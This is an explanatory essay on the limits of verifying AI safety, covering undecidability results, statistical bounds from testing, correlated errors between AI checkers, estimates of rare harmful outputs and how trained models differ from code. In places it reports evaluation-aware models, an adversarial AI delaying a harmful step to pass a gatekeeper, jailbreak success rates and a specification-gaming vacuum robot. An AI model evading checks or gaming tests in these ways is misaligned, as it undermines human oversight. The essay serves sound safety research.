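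*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and opens a safe if it finds one. Anyone who could say for certain whether the safe will stay shut would have settled the conjecture, which has been open for nearly three centuries.

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, reached a similar result for agents, which repeatedly take in information and act on it. He treats an agent as a rule that determines the next action from the full history of what the agent has perceived and done. A standard of conduct is then a set of acceptable histories, so it can depend on context. For example, a bank transfer may be acceptable only after the customer approves it. Jilk assumes that some acceptable action is always available, so a well-behaved agent is possible. By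 Rice's theorem, no automatic procedure can decide for every agent whether it always keeps to the standard.

### One program at a time

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge pointed out in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers do not need a procedure that works for every possible program, because they want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is easy to predict. CSER compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

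This reply is correct, and Jilk had conceded in his own paper that his theorem does not rule out a manual proof that a particular agent behaves well. The operating-system core seL4 has had a proof of this kind since 2009, and Rice's theorem did not prevent it.

People can sometimes prove whether a program will stop, even in famously hard cases. Researchers built a Turing machine, a bare mathematical model of a computer, that stops only if the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers is false. The machine has just 744 states, which are roughly its instructions. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Levent Alpöge released a computer-checked proof of the hypothesis on 20 November 2026, so people now know that the machine will never stop.

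To show how hard containment would be, Alfonseca and colleagues noted in 2016 that experts could not prove whether about 40 tiny machines, with only five working states each, run forever. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) describes how researchers have since settled the five-state case by analysing 181,385,789 machines. There is still no general method for deciding whether a machine runs forever, and larger machines remain unsolved.

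If someone proves Goldbach's conjecture, a checker could accept the proof as evidence that the program will never open the safe, provided it proves the right statement. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a misleading version of the conjecture in Lean. It replaced an exact equality with a subtraction that never goes below zero, so 3 and 3 counted as two primes that add up to 20. All six proof checks accepted it.

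CSER's analogy has a limit, because a particular program can be safe even if no proof of its safety exists. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built a machine with 7,910 states that presumably runs forever, and showed that this cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics if those axioms are consistent. But they designed the machine to have this property, and nothing suggests that an AI system built for ordinary work would resemble it. CSER says that writing a program that is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. That seems right at least for safety, since few engineers would accidentally make a harmful action depend on an open problem in number theory.

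### Must a general intelligence run arbitrary programs?

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program. They grant that formal verification works for restricted kinds of programs, such as train-scheduling software, but argue that restricted programs could not help with problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change. They conclude that judging a superintelligence that can run any program is as hard as judging every program.

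CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems people care about are not arbitrary. CSER adds that people can also follow any program with pencil and paper, and nobody calls people unpredictable in principle for that reason. The first point may be true, but AI agents in 2026 routinely write and run programs, and the restriction would remove much of their value.

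A better reply comes from the original proof, in which HaltHarm begins by running an arbitrary program. Alfonseca and colleagues say that this step cannot harm anyone because the program is isolated. So a system can run any program and still be provably safe. For example, an engineer could easily prove that a computer with no network connection never sends an email, even if it runs whatever programs customers bring and then discards the results. HaltHarm is undecidable because its next action depends on whether the arbitrary program stops, not merely because it runs one.

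A useful AI must base some of its actions on the results of its programs. For this case Jilk considers a "deontological governor", a separate program that allows each proposed action only if it conforms to the rules. The governor only has to detect and block HaltHarm's harmful command when it comes, without predicting whether it ever will. Jilk thinks a governor would be fairly easy to build and prove correct if a program can check the rules, and it would not need to change as the agent learned.

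Jilk also sees a difficulty if the agent can create successors. To approve a successor, the governor would have to determine whether that successor will always behave well, which is the same undecidable question. Developers could require every successor to work behind a copy of the same governor, but the successors would then need the same inputs and outputs as the original agent. Jilk is also unsure whether a governor could always verify that an agent had installed the copy properly.

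### Is a trained model an arbitrary program?

Some people make another version of the argument in online discussions of AI safety. They reason that a trained model is in effect an arbitrary program, because it consists of numbers that nobody designed. They add that, by Rice's theorem, nobody can prove anything interesting about an arbitrary program, and they conclude that no AI made by current methods can be aligned. Critics object that developers only need a proof about one model. Defenders answer that developers do not know in advance which model they will get from training, so they need a method that works on any model that training produces.

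The word "arbitrary" has two meanings here. In the everyday sense, a model is arbitrary if nobody chose its details. In Rice's theorem, it means that a procedure has to work for every program in a language powerful enough to express any calculation. A language model of a fixed size is much more limited. It does a known number of multiplications and additions for each word it produces, so the calculation for each word always stops.

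A language model also accepts only finitely many inputs. If its vocabulary has 100,000 words and pieces of words, and a prompt can contain up to 1,000 of them, there are about 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts. In principle, engineers could check the model's output for every prompt. In practice there are far too many, since the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But the obstacle is the number of prompts, and a clever proof can sometimes cover a huge number of cases without checking each one, as the proofs about 64-bit numbers do.

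The forum argument is stronger for a model that works as an agent, storing notes in files and running code. If nobody limits its storage or running time, the whole system may be able to do any calculation, and no procedure could then judge every such agent. Developers could still use a method that approves some agents and rejects any it cannot judge.

In any case, the conclusion is too strong. A model may be well behaved even if nobody can prove it, just as the Goldbach program may be safe.

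### What a checker can confirm

Pérez-Acle gives the most detailed account of what is and is not possible. The paper considers a setting close to how people use AI agents, in which an assistant writes small programs and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper must back every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in a finite time. For each of three rules, the paper asks whether such evidence exists for every program that breaks the rule and for every program that keeps it.

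| Rule | Evidence for every violation? | Evidence for every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never take a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

If a program takes a forbidden action, the number of steps before it does so is evidence that anyone can check by running the program for that long. But a program that has behaved well for a thousand steps may still misbehave on the next one, and by Turing's result, no other kind of evidence can prove safety for every safe program.

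Secrets are harder to protect. The gatekeeper can run two copies of a program with different secrets and compare what they publish. If one copy publishes a number and the other publishes nothing, there may be a leak, or the second copy may just be slow. The rule about answering requests has a similar problem, because the gatekeeper can't tell a late answer from one that will never come. Even a program that has answered a thousand customers may fail to answer the next.

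Pérez-Acle therefore advises writing rules that require a program to do something visible, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. Such rules are easier to certify because a finite record can show whether the program complied.

The paper also shows how to write a safe program that a given gatekeeper will never approve. The program searches for evidence of its own safety that the gatekeeper would accept, and takes the forbidden action if it finds any. A gatekeeper that never makes mistakes cannot approve the program, because approval would make it dangerous. So the search never succeeds, and the program never takes the forbidden action.

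### What a time limit changes

Real programs do not run forever, and real computers have finite memory. If a program may run for only T steps, the gatekeeper can run it in isolation for T steps and see whether it takes the forbidden action. Undecidability may still matter in practice, even with these limits.

But Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that is always right cannot do much better than this. In a proof resembling Turing's, a program runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicted. If the gatekeeper reaches a verdict well before the time limit, the program has time to make that verdict wrong, so a gatekeeper that is right about every program must use nearly the whole limit. Pérez-Acle tested this on eight simple gatekeepers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The one that ran the program for the full time was always right,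 and each of the other seven was wrong every time about the program written to defeat it.

A program with finite memory can be checked in principle, but the check can take far too long. With m bits of memory, the program can be in at most 2ᵐ different states, so if it has not misbehaved after 2ᵐ steps, it has started repeating itself and will never misbehave. With only 300 bits, the check could take 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps.

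Engineers can avoid the problem by rejecting any program that a checker can't prove safe. For example, the Linux kernel accepts certain small extension programs only if its built-in checker can prove them safe. The checker rejects some harmless programs, so programmers have to rewrite them in a form it can verify.

### How often do hard cases come up?

To see how often ordinary programs take the forbidden action, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones, each 4 to 24 instructions long. About 1.6 per cent did, nearly all of them early. Among unsafe programs of 24 instructions, a test of 8 steps missed 30.2 per cent, one of 16 steps missed 2.9 per cent and one of 32 steps missed 0.2 per cent. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none at any program length.

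The Goldbach program, by contrast, passed every test up to a million steps, by which time it had checked every even number up to 2,000,004. Longer tests would not help much, since mathematicians already know there is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. Pérez-Acle also tried a program based on a false claim, that every square is below one million, and it failed the test at step 1,001.

Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". This is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The error rates leave out programs whose true behaviour the analysis could not settle, and these probably include the hard cases. Random strings of 24 instructions are also a poor stand-in for the code a capable AI writes. The simulations are reassuring about accidents but not about sabotage, because an AI that wanted to get a harmful program past a gatekeeper would be an adversary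 and could delay the harmful step for as long as it liked.

### A limit based on complexity

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) argues for a different limit. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because they have no pattern to exploit, so the program has to contain nearly the whole list.

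Hasan considers single records of an AI system's behaviour, each made up of an input, the system's output and a policy that the output should satisfy. The theorem is that, for any fixed and reliable system of proof, there is a size beyond which nobody can prove this combined statement about any record x:

x complies with the policy, and K(x) > n

Suppose someone could prove it for n = 1,000,000. A program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one of this form, and print the x in it. The program would have to contain the rules of proof, which might take 10,000 bits, and the number n, which takes about 20. So a program of about 10,020 bits would print a record that supposedly needs more than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

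The proof is sound, but the difficulty comes entirely from the claim about complexity. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that nobody can prove K(x) > n for large n, and adding a claim about a policy to an unprovable statement leaves it unprovable. It does not follow, as Hasan concludes, that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant record above a given complexity. Suppose the policy is that a car must brake when its sensor reads less than 20 metres to an obstacle. A record may include a camera image full of random noise, which makes its complexity very high. A verifier can still prove that the car complied by checking only the distance and the brake command, and it can do this for every such record. Hasan's own remedy, attaching a proof of compliance to each record, depends on those proofs existing.

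### The theorems and a working AI system

Suppose a company wants to use an AI agent to run a water-treatment plant. The theorems rule out a scanner that can read any agent's code and always give a correct verdict about its behaviour. They do not prevent the company from proving that its own agent can never send a command to open a particular valve, if engineers put a simple filter that has been proved correct between the agent and the valve.

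In their survey *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) classify Rice's theorem and the containment result as limits on deduction, and conclude that these limits "deny 100%-guarantees for security". They are fairly restrained, however, and also found that some impossibility theorems are too specific or rest on hidden assumptions that limit their use. Even their conclusion is too broad if it covers every property of every system, since a filter on one valve can be proved correct.

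The company's real goal is safe water, but Jilk argues that a rule about actions cannot guarantee good outcomes without a complete model of the world, and Smith's point is that every model leaves something out. Jilk gives the example of an AI with a rule never to kill a human. Its designers could list weapons and poisons, but the list would never be complete, and an AI that gained from killing someone would find a method that was not on it. A perfect procedure for the halting problem would not solve this. Jilk concludes that people should stop using the "language of certainty" about general AI.

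The theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues would hold equally for an AI that failed every day and for one that failed once in a million years. They note that people run billions of programs without proof that their phones will not start a nuclear war, and are rightly confident that the phones won't. They doubt the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but say computability theory cannot settle the question.

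## How much confidence can testing give?

People's confidence in their phones comes from experience. Engineers can make this kind of reasoning precise by running a system many times, counting the failures, and calculating how high its true failure rate could still be.

### What a clean record shows

As before, if a system fails independently with probability p on each trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the value of p that would give such a clean record only 5 per cent of the time:

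(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

An assistant that gets through 10,000 test conversations without a failure could therefore fail 0.03 per cent of the time. At a billion conversations a day, that would be 300,000 failures. The true number may be zero, but the tests cannot show that. Lowering the upper limit to one failure a day would take three billion test conversations without a failure. A single failure in that many would raise the limit to about 1.6 a day.

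Yampolskiy imagines a system that makes a billion decisions a second. It would take about 430 years of failure-free testing at full speed to show that the system had a 50% chance of running for a century without failing.

### Failure rates too low to measure

A common requirement for airliner systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test for a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once in ten billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

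Fixing faults as they appear and projecting the improvement forward may still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment, in which six repairs cut one program's failure rate from 98 per cent of inputs to 0.08 per cent. If the trend continued, the program would meet the airliner target after 23 repairs. But by then the faults would be so rare that finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

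Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that can be tested much faster than they are used. If a system acts only once a month and engineers can test it ten times a second, testing would take just 16 days. AI developers can speed up testing in this way to some extent, by running thousands of copies of a model at once and getting through years of conversations in a day. But Butler and Finelli also pointed out that testers have to decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. This is a serious problem when the answer is a legal opinion or a large program.

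Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record says about the future. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they found that the chance of a further t hours without failure, after t₀ clean hours, is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50 per cent chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and only a 10 per cent chance of running another 9,000. To have a 50 per cent chance of running another billion hours without failure, it must already have run a billion.

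Engineers rarely start with no opinion. They may know that the same team used the same methods on ten earlier systems, all of which met their targets. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, after n successes in n projects the next one has an expected chance of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 11/12 after ten. That leaves a chance of about 8 per cent that the new system will miss its target, and it assumes that the new project is like the old ones. Combining such a history with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. Someone who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only 1,000, needs almost that much confidence before testing begins.

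Because repairs can add new faults, Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a repaired program except to run it for a long time again.

Aviation regulators responded by asking for good engineering practice instead of setting a numerical target for software faults. British nuclear guidelines were more cautious. Under them, plant designers were to assume that safety software fails at least once in 10,000 demands, however good it looks, and to add separate protection. Littlewood and Strigini seem to prefer this approach.

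### Programs that fail together

Several programs that do the same job can be combined by majority vote into a system much more reliable than any one of them. As with Lean's proof checkers, the benefit depends on how different the programs' faults are. If three programs each fail on one in a million inputs and their failures are unrelated, the majority is wrong on only about three inputs in a trillion. If they always fail on the same inputs, the vote is no more reliable than a single program.

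In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked alone from the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

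Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Students at different universities had made the same mistakes. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line.

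Some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately tend to make mistakes in the same places. Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied only one small problem, and they thought voting might still work if engineers allowed for shared faults.

In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*). They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many programs made the same geometric mistake. To find the smallest circle around three points, they computed the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller one sometimes contains them.

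Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting is good at removing mistakes that only one program makes, but it did much less about mistakes the programs shared, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

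Developers now often use one AI model to check another's work, so shared mistakes matter for safety too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap most among accurate models and among models that share a developer or base design.

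Using a checker from a different family of models helps a little. In November 2026, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* compared pairs of models, drawn from 15 models in five families, as they judged the same claims. The correlation between their errors, as read from the models' internal activity, was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. Suppose two checkers each miss 10 per cent of dangerous outputs. If their errors were unrelated, 1 per cent of dangerous outputs would get past both. With a correlation of 0.26, about 3.3 per cent would, and with 0.36, about 4.2 per cent. A second checker is still well worth having, but multiplying the two miss rates understates how much gets past both by a factor of three or four.

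### Driverless cars

Some AI systems can be tested enough to estimate how often they fail. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has analysed more than 270 million miles of driving through June 2026. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the company found its taxis had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

This is a lot of evidence because injury crashes are fairly common. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers on the same roads have four injury crashes per million miles. They would have 1,080 over the whole distance, and an 82 per cent reduction would leave about 194. Chance might change that number by 30 in either direction, which is far too little to explain a gap of almost 900.

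Deaths are much rarer, at a little over one per 100 million miles on American roads. Even if nobody had died in 270 million miles, the 3/n bound would only put the cars' death rate below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the rate for human drivers. The record can show that the cars injure fewer people, but it would have to be many times longer to show by itself that they kill far fewer.

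The comparison also depends on which human drivers are considered comparable, and Waymo did the analysis itself. It covers only the roads and conditions its cars encountered. On 11 November 2026, California barred the cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, so a count of injury crashes would not have included these incidents. Because cars in a fleet run the same software, many can make the same mistake, as several did here, and a bad update could affect all of them in a day.

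### Why advanced AI is harder to test

A test predicts performance only if the test cases resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to calculate a program's reliability in one setting from tests in another. Language models can be sensitive to small changes in wording. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, took about 300 harmful requests and had another model reword each one 25 times without trying to trick anyone. A small model called Phi-4 gave a harmful answer about once in a million tries when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19 per cent of the time when asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread". This was the worst of the 25 rewordings, but a user could easily have typed it.

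Some users are also looking for the failures. Suppose one prompt in a trillion gets a model to explain how to make a weapon. Ten million random test prompts would almost certainly miss it, and the risk would be tiny if people typed prompts at random. But an attacker searches for such a prompt, and can then reuse it and share it. Sometimes an attacker only needs to repeat the same request. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, gave a harmful answer to only 1.6 per cent of harmful requests when it produced its most likely reply. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74 per cent of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

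Developers also replace their models often. Retraining changes weights throughout the model, so strictly speaking the count of clean trials returns to zero with each version. The old version's record is then evidence about a similar product, which Littlewood and Strigini thought justified only modest confidence. People use a popular assistant perhaps 30 billion times in a month, far more than any aircraft system, but nobody checks every conversation, and the evidence comes after release.

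Tests give even less confidence when a system can detect that it is being tested. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. However many of these tests the cars passed, the results could not show how much they polluted on the road.

Language models can often recognise tests too, without anyone programming them to do so. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would elsewhere. But if it behaves differently, the 3/n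 bound applies only to its behaviour in tests, and running more of the same tests would not help.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each test. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer 9,999 times and a harmful one once. A tester who records only whether an answer was safe or harmful will probably record "safe" and miss that this prompt is riskier than most.

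Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability p that each prompt gets a bad answer, and how the highest p grows as the set of prompts gets larger. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict hundred-year floods from shorter records, suggests that −ln(−ln p) for the riskiest prompt should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. If the riskiest of 100 prompts gets a bad answer once in 10,000 tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 gets one once in 1,000, the line predicts about 1 in 180 for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and about 1 in 50 for the riskiest of 100,000.

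They tested this on Claude models with prompts that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to the ten riskiest prompts in a sample of 100 to 1,000, used it to forecast the risk of the worst prompt among up to 90,000, and compared the forecast with the real figure. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the real figure 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. But the average miss was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off.

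For most of these trials they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that is much cheaper than collecting thousands of replies and judging each one. Angell and colleagues found a way to reduce the cost of measuring harmful answers in general. They alter a copy of the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers far more often, collect its answers, and correct for the change. If the altered copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as only a thousandth of a failure:

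estimated rate = average of [P(answer from original) / P(answer from altered copy)] × [1 if harmful, 0 if not]

With 500 samples, the method could estimate rates of harmful answers of around 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need 10 to 20 times as many samples to do the same. The method was tested only on small open models that answered one question at a time. It requires access to the model's weights, and it relies on a second model to decide which answers are harmful, so any mistakes the second model makes directly affect the estimate.

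Outsiders usually have no access to the weights of the leading models. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, offer a method that needs only a model's replies. It starts with random prompts, keeps those that get the worst replies, makes small changes to them, and repeats. If one prompt in ten passes each of four rounds, the behaviour at the end has a probability of about 1 in 10,000. With as few as 200 tests, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long replies. The estimates varied a great deal with how they generated the artificial prompts, and they warn against treating the estimates as rates in real use.

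All of these methods need test prompts that resemble real ones. Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, and left adaptive attackers to future work. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the sample, but a model tested on 1,000 prompts may face a million times as many in a day. Estimates can also fail for the rarest behaviours. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that one standard method, which searches for inputs that trigger a chosen output, often finds none for the rarest outputs and so estimates their probability as zero.

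## Is a trained model like ordinary software?

Most of the evidence that complex software always has faults comes from programs that people wrote line by line. A trained model runs on a computer like other software, but its behaviour comes from weights that nobody wrote. That evidence is a good guide to trained models only if weights go wrong in the ways that code does. Weights seem worse than code in some respects and are much better in others.

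### Finding and repairing a fault

Kane (2025), in *Why your boss isn't worried about AI*, lists beliefs that are true of ordinary software but false of AI. One is that clever people can find a bug by reading the code carefully. Kane traces most of a model's bad behaviour to its training data, which is too large for anyone to read. One popular collection of web text contains 11.25 trillion words and would take a person more than 85,000 years to read. When a model makes a mistake, researchers can only guess which parts of the data were responsible.

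Repairs to a trained model are also less precise. Suppose a simple junk filter gives a message 1.2 points for being in a foreign language and 0.5 for mentioning money, and moves anything above 1 to the junk folder. A letter in Portuguese from a customer's aunt scores 1.2 and goes to junk. The engineers retrain the filter on more family letters, which lowers the language weight to 0.4. The aunt's letters now arrive, but so does a Spanish scam that mentions money, whose score drops from 1.7 to 0.9. If the filter had used a written rule against Portuguese, a programmer could have deleted it without affecting Spanish messages. A large model has billions of weights, and a single one can affect many behaviours. Kane concludes that developers never know that a fault is gone, only that it no longer appears for the prompts they tried.

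Even that can take many tries, because a model's choice of words is partly random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that each of the four models tested could refuse a harmful request one time and answer it another.

Kane's comparison makes ordinary software look slightly better than it is. In the essay's notes, Kane concedes that its claims don't hold for programs that run on several computers at once, and hints that old bugs do come back if programmers don't write tests for them. Patches to ordinary code can also cause new problems, as may have happened in some of the outages of November 2026. But a programmer can see which lines a patch changes and work out what depends on them, whereas retraining changes weights throughout the model.

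Developers do have some rougher tools, including one that Pope (2023) describes in *My Objections to “We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. Engineers train a model a little further on some task and subtract the old weights from the new ones. Adding this difference to a model makes it better at the task, and subtracting it makes the model worse at it. A developer could try to remove an unwanted skill this way without knowing where in the model it is, but would still have to test everything else the model does afterwards.

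### The same recipe can give different models

If a programmer compiles the same code twice, the two programs behave alike. Training is less predictable because the weights start from random values and the examples are shown in a random order. A number called the seed usually determines both the starting values and the order.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on the standard test. It is like having more unknowns than equations. If the only check is that x + y = 10, then x = 3 with y = 7 and x = 9 with y = 1 both pass, and the difference shows only when someone needs x by itself.

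Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed. On the standard test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated photographs, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on the standard photographs barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

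The effect was smaller but still present in ten copies of a system that looks for diabetic eye disease. Their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. A clinic with that camera could not have told from the standard test whether it had one of the better or worse copies.

Later work on language models is more reassuring, at least about averages. *PolyPythias* (2025) describes 45 new training runs of small language models, with nine seeds at each of five model sizes. Training went much the same way regardless of the seed, apart from some outliers.

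Models trained in the same way can still differ in which prompts make them fail. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 models with a billion weights each. The models came from 25 different collections of training text, with three training runs per collection, and all had the same safety training. The researchers tested every model on 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get around the safety training, and recorded how often each one worked. These success rates had a correlation of 0.984 between two models from the same run, which differed only in the seed for the safety training. The correlation was 0.811 between separate runs on the same text and 0.779 between runs on different text. The drop in correlation from a new run was therefore about five times as large as the further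 drop from changing the text.

Chang and colleagues also repeated one training run twice on their own computers, using the original text, code and seed. The new models' weaknesses matched the original's, and each other's, only slightly more closely than those of models trained with different seeds. This is probably because tiny variations in the hardware's arithmetic build up over a long training run. A developer may therefore be unable to reproduce a model even with the same text, code and seed.

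The models still shared most of their weaknesses. The most effective 10 per cent of jailbreaks against one model worked about 93 per cent as often against a model from another training run on the same text. The models were also small, and leading models may vary either more or less between runs.

### What counts as correct behaviour

Programmers test ordinary software against cases they set out in advance. *AI Is Not Software* gives the usual rule that a program is incorrect and needs fixing if it fails even one of these tests. No language model has ever met this standard.

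Developers also have trouble defining correct behaviour. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a long description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it "an interface, not an implementation" because it describes the behaviour the company wants but not how to produce it. The company admits that its models do not fully match the document. Training may lag behind changes to the text, it may accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then fail in new situations. OpenAI treats training that teaches the wrong behaviour as a serious bug, but it may respond by changing either the model or the document, so the document is not a complete statement of what the company intended.

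In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues tested how far such documents determine a model's behaviour. They had AI models write more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable principles. In one, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will save 50 per cent on IT costs. Twelve leading models of the time gave substantially different responses to more than 70,000 of the requests.

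Three AI judges then checked the responses of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. On requests where the models disagreed most, a majority of the judges found fault with all five responses in 9.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.7 per cent where the models disagreed least. Some of these requests brought the Model Spec's principles into conflict. Any two judges agreed only about 70 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues chose difficult requests, so the percentages do not apply to everyday use. But if careful readers of a specification cannot agree on whether a response meets it, a proof that a model meets it would not mean much.

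On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version that builds on five values, so that models can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Relying on judgment may well lead to better behaviour than a longer list of rules, but it gives testers less to check.

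Ordinary software can also be built to the wrong specification. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, note that a correct specification can be harder to write than correct code. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which repeatedly dumps its dirt on the floor and cleans it up again. Nobody can prove that a specification matches what people want, because there is no formal statement of what people want to check it against.

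According to Russell and colleagues, the main difference is that AI systems act in surroundings their designers only partly know, while the correctness of an ordinary program depends on a machine its designers know well. The difference is partly one of degree. A word processor has no complete specification either, but its users can do only what its menus allow, while users of an AI assistant can ask for anything.

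### What networks tolerate

In other ways, trained models are sturdier than code. Developers often compress a model by rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4, so that each weight has 16 possible values instead of 65,536. The compressed model usually works nearly as well. If someone rounded the numbers in a browser's machine code that coarsely, the browser would not start.

One reason is that each step in a network adds up many small contributions. Suppose a step adds 10,000 products, and rounding shifts each by about one unit, some up and some down. Most of the shifts cancel, and the total typically moves by only about √10,000 = 100 units. It would move by 10,000 only if every shift went the same way. Some language models do have individual weights whose removal reduces the output to gibberish, but such weights are rare.

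Pope also notes that engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance, or join parts of two separately trained models without retraining them. A computer would not run with its hard drive and processor swapped. Pope adds that larger models tend to be more robust, whereas a rocket with fuel tanks twice the size would probably explode.

Trained models also cope better with sloppy input. A missing bracket can stop a program from running, but a chatbot will usually answer a question that contains three spelling mistakes. A hand-written program may crash or do something absurd when it is given a case its programmer forgot. A model has learned broad patterns from a vast number of examples, and the nearest one is often good enough for an unfamiliar case.

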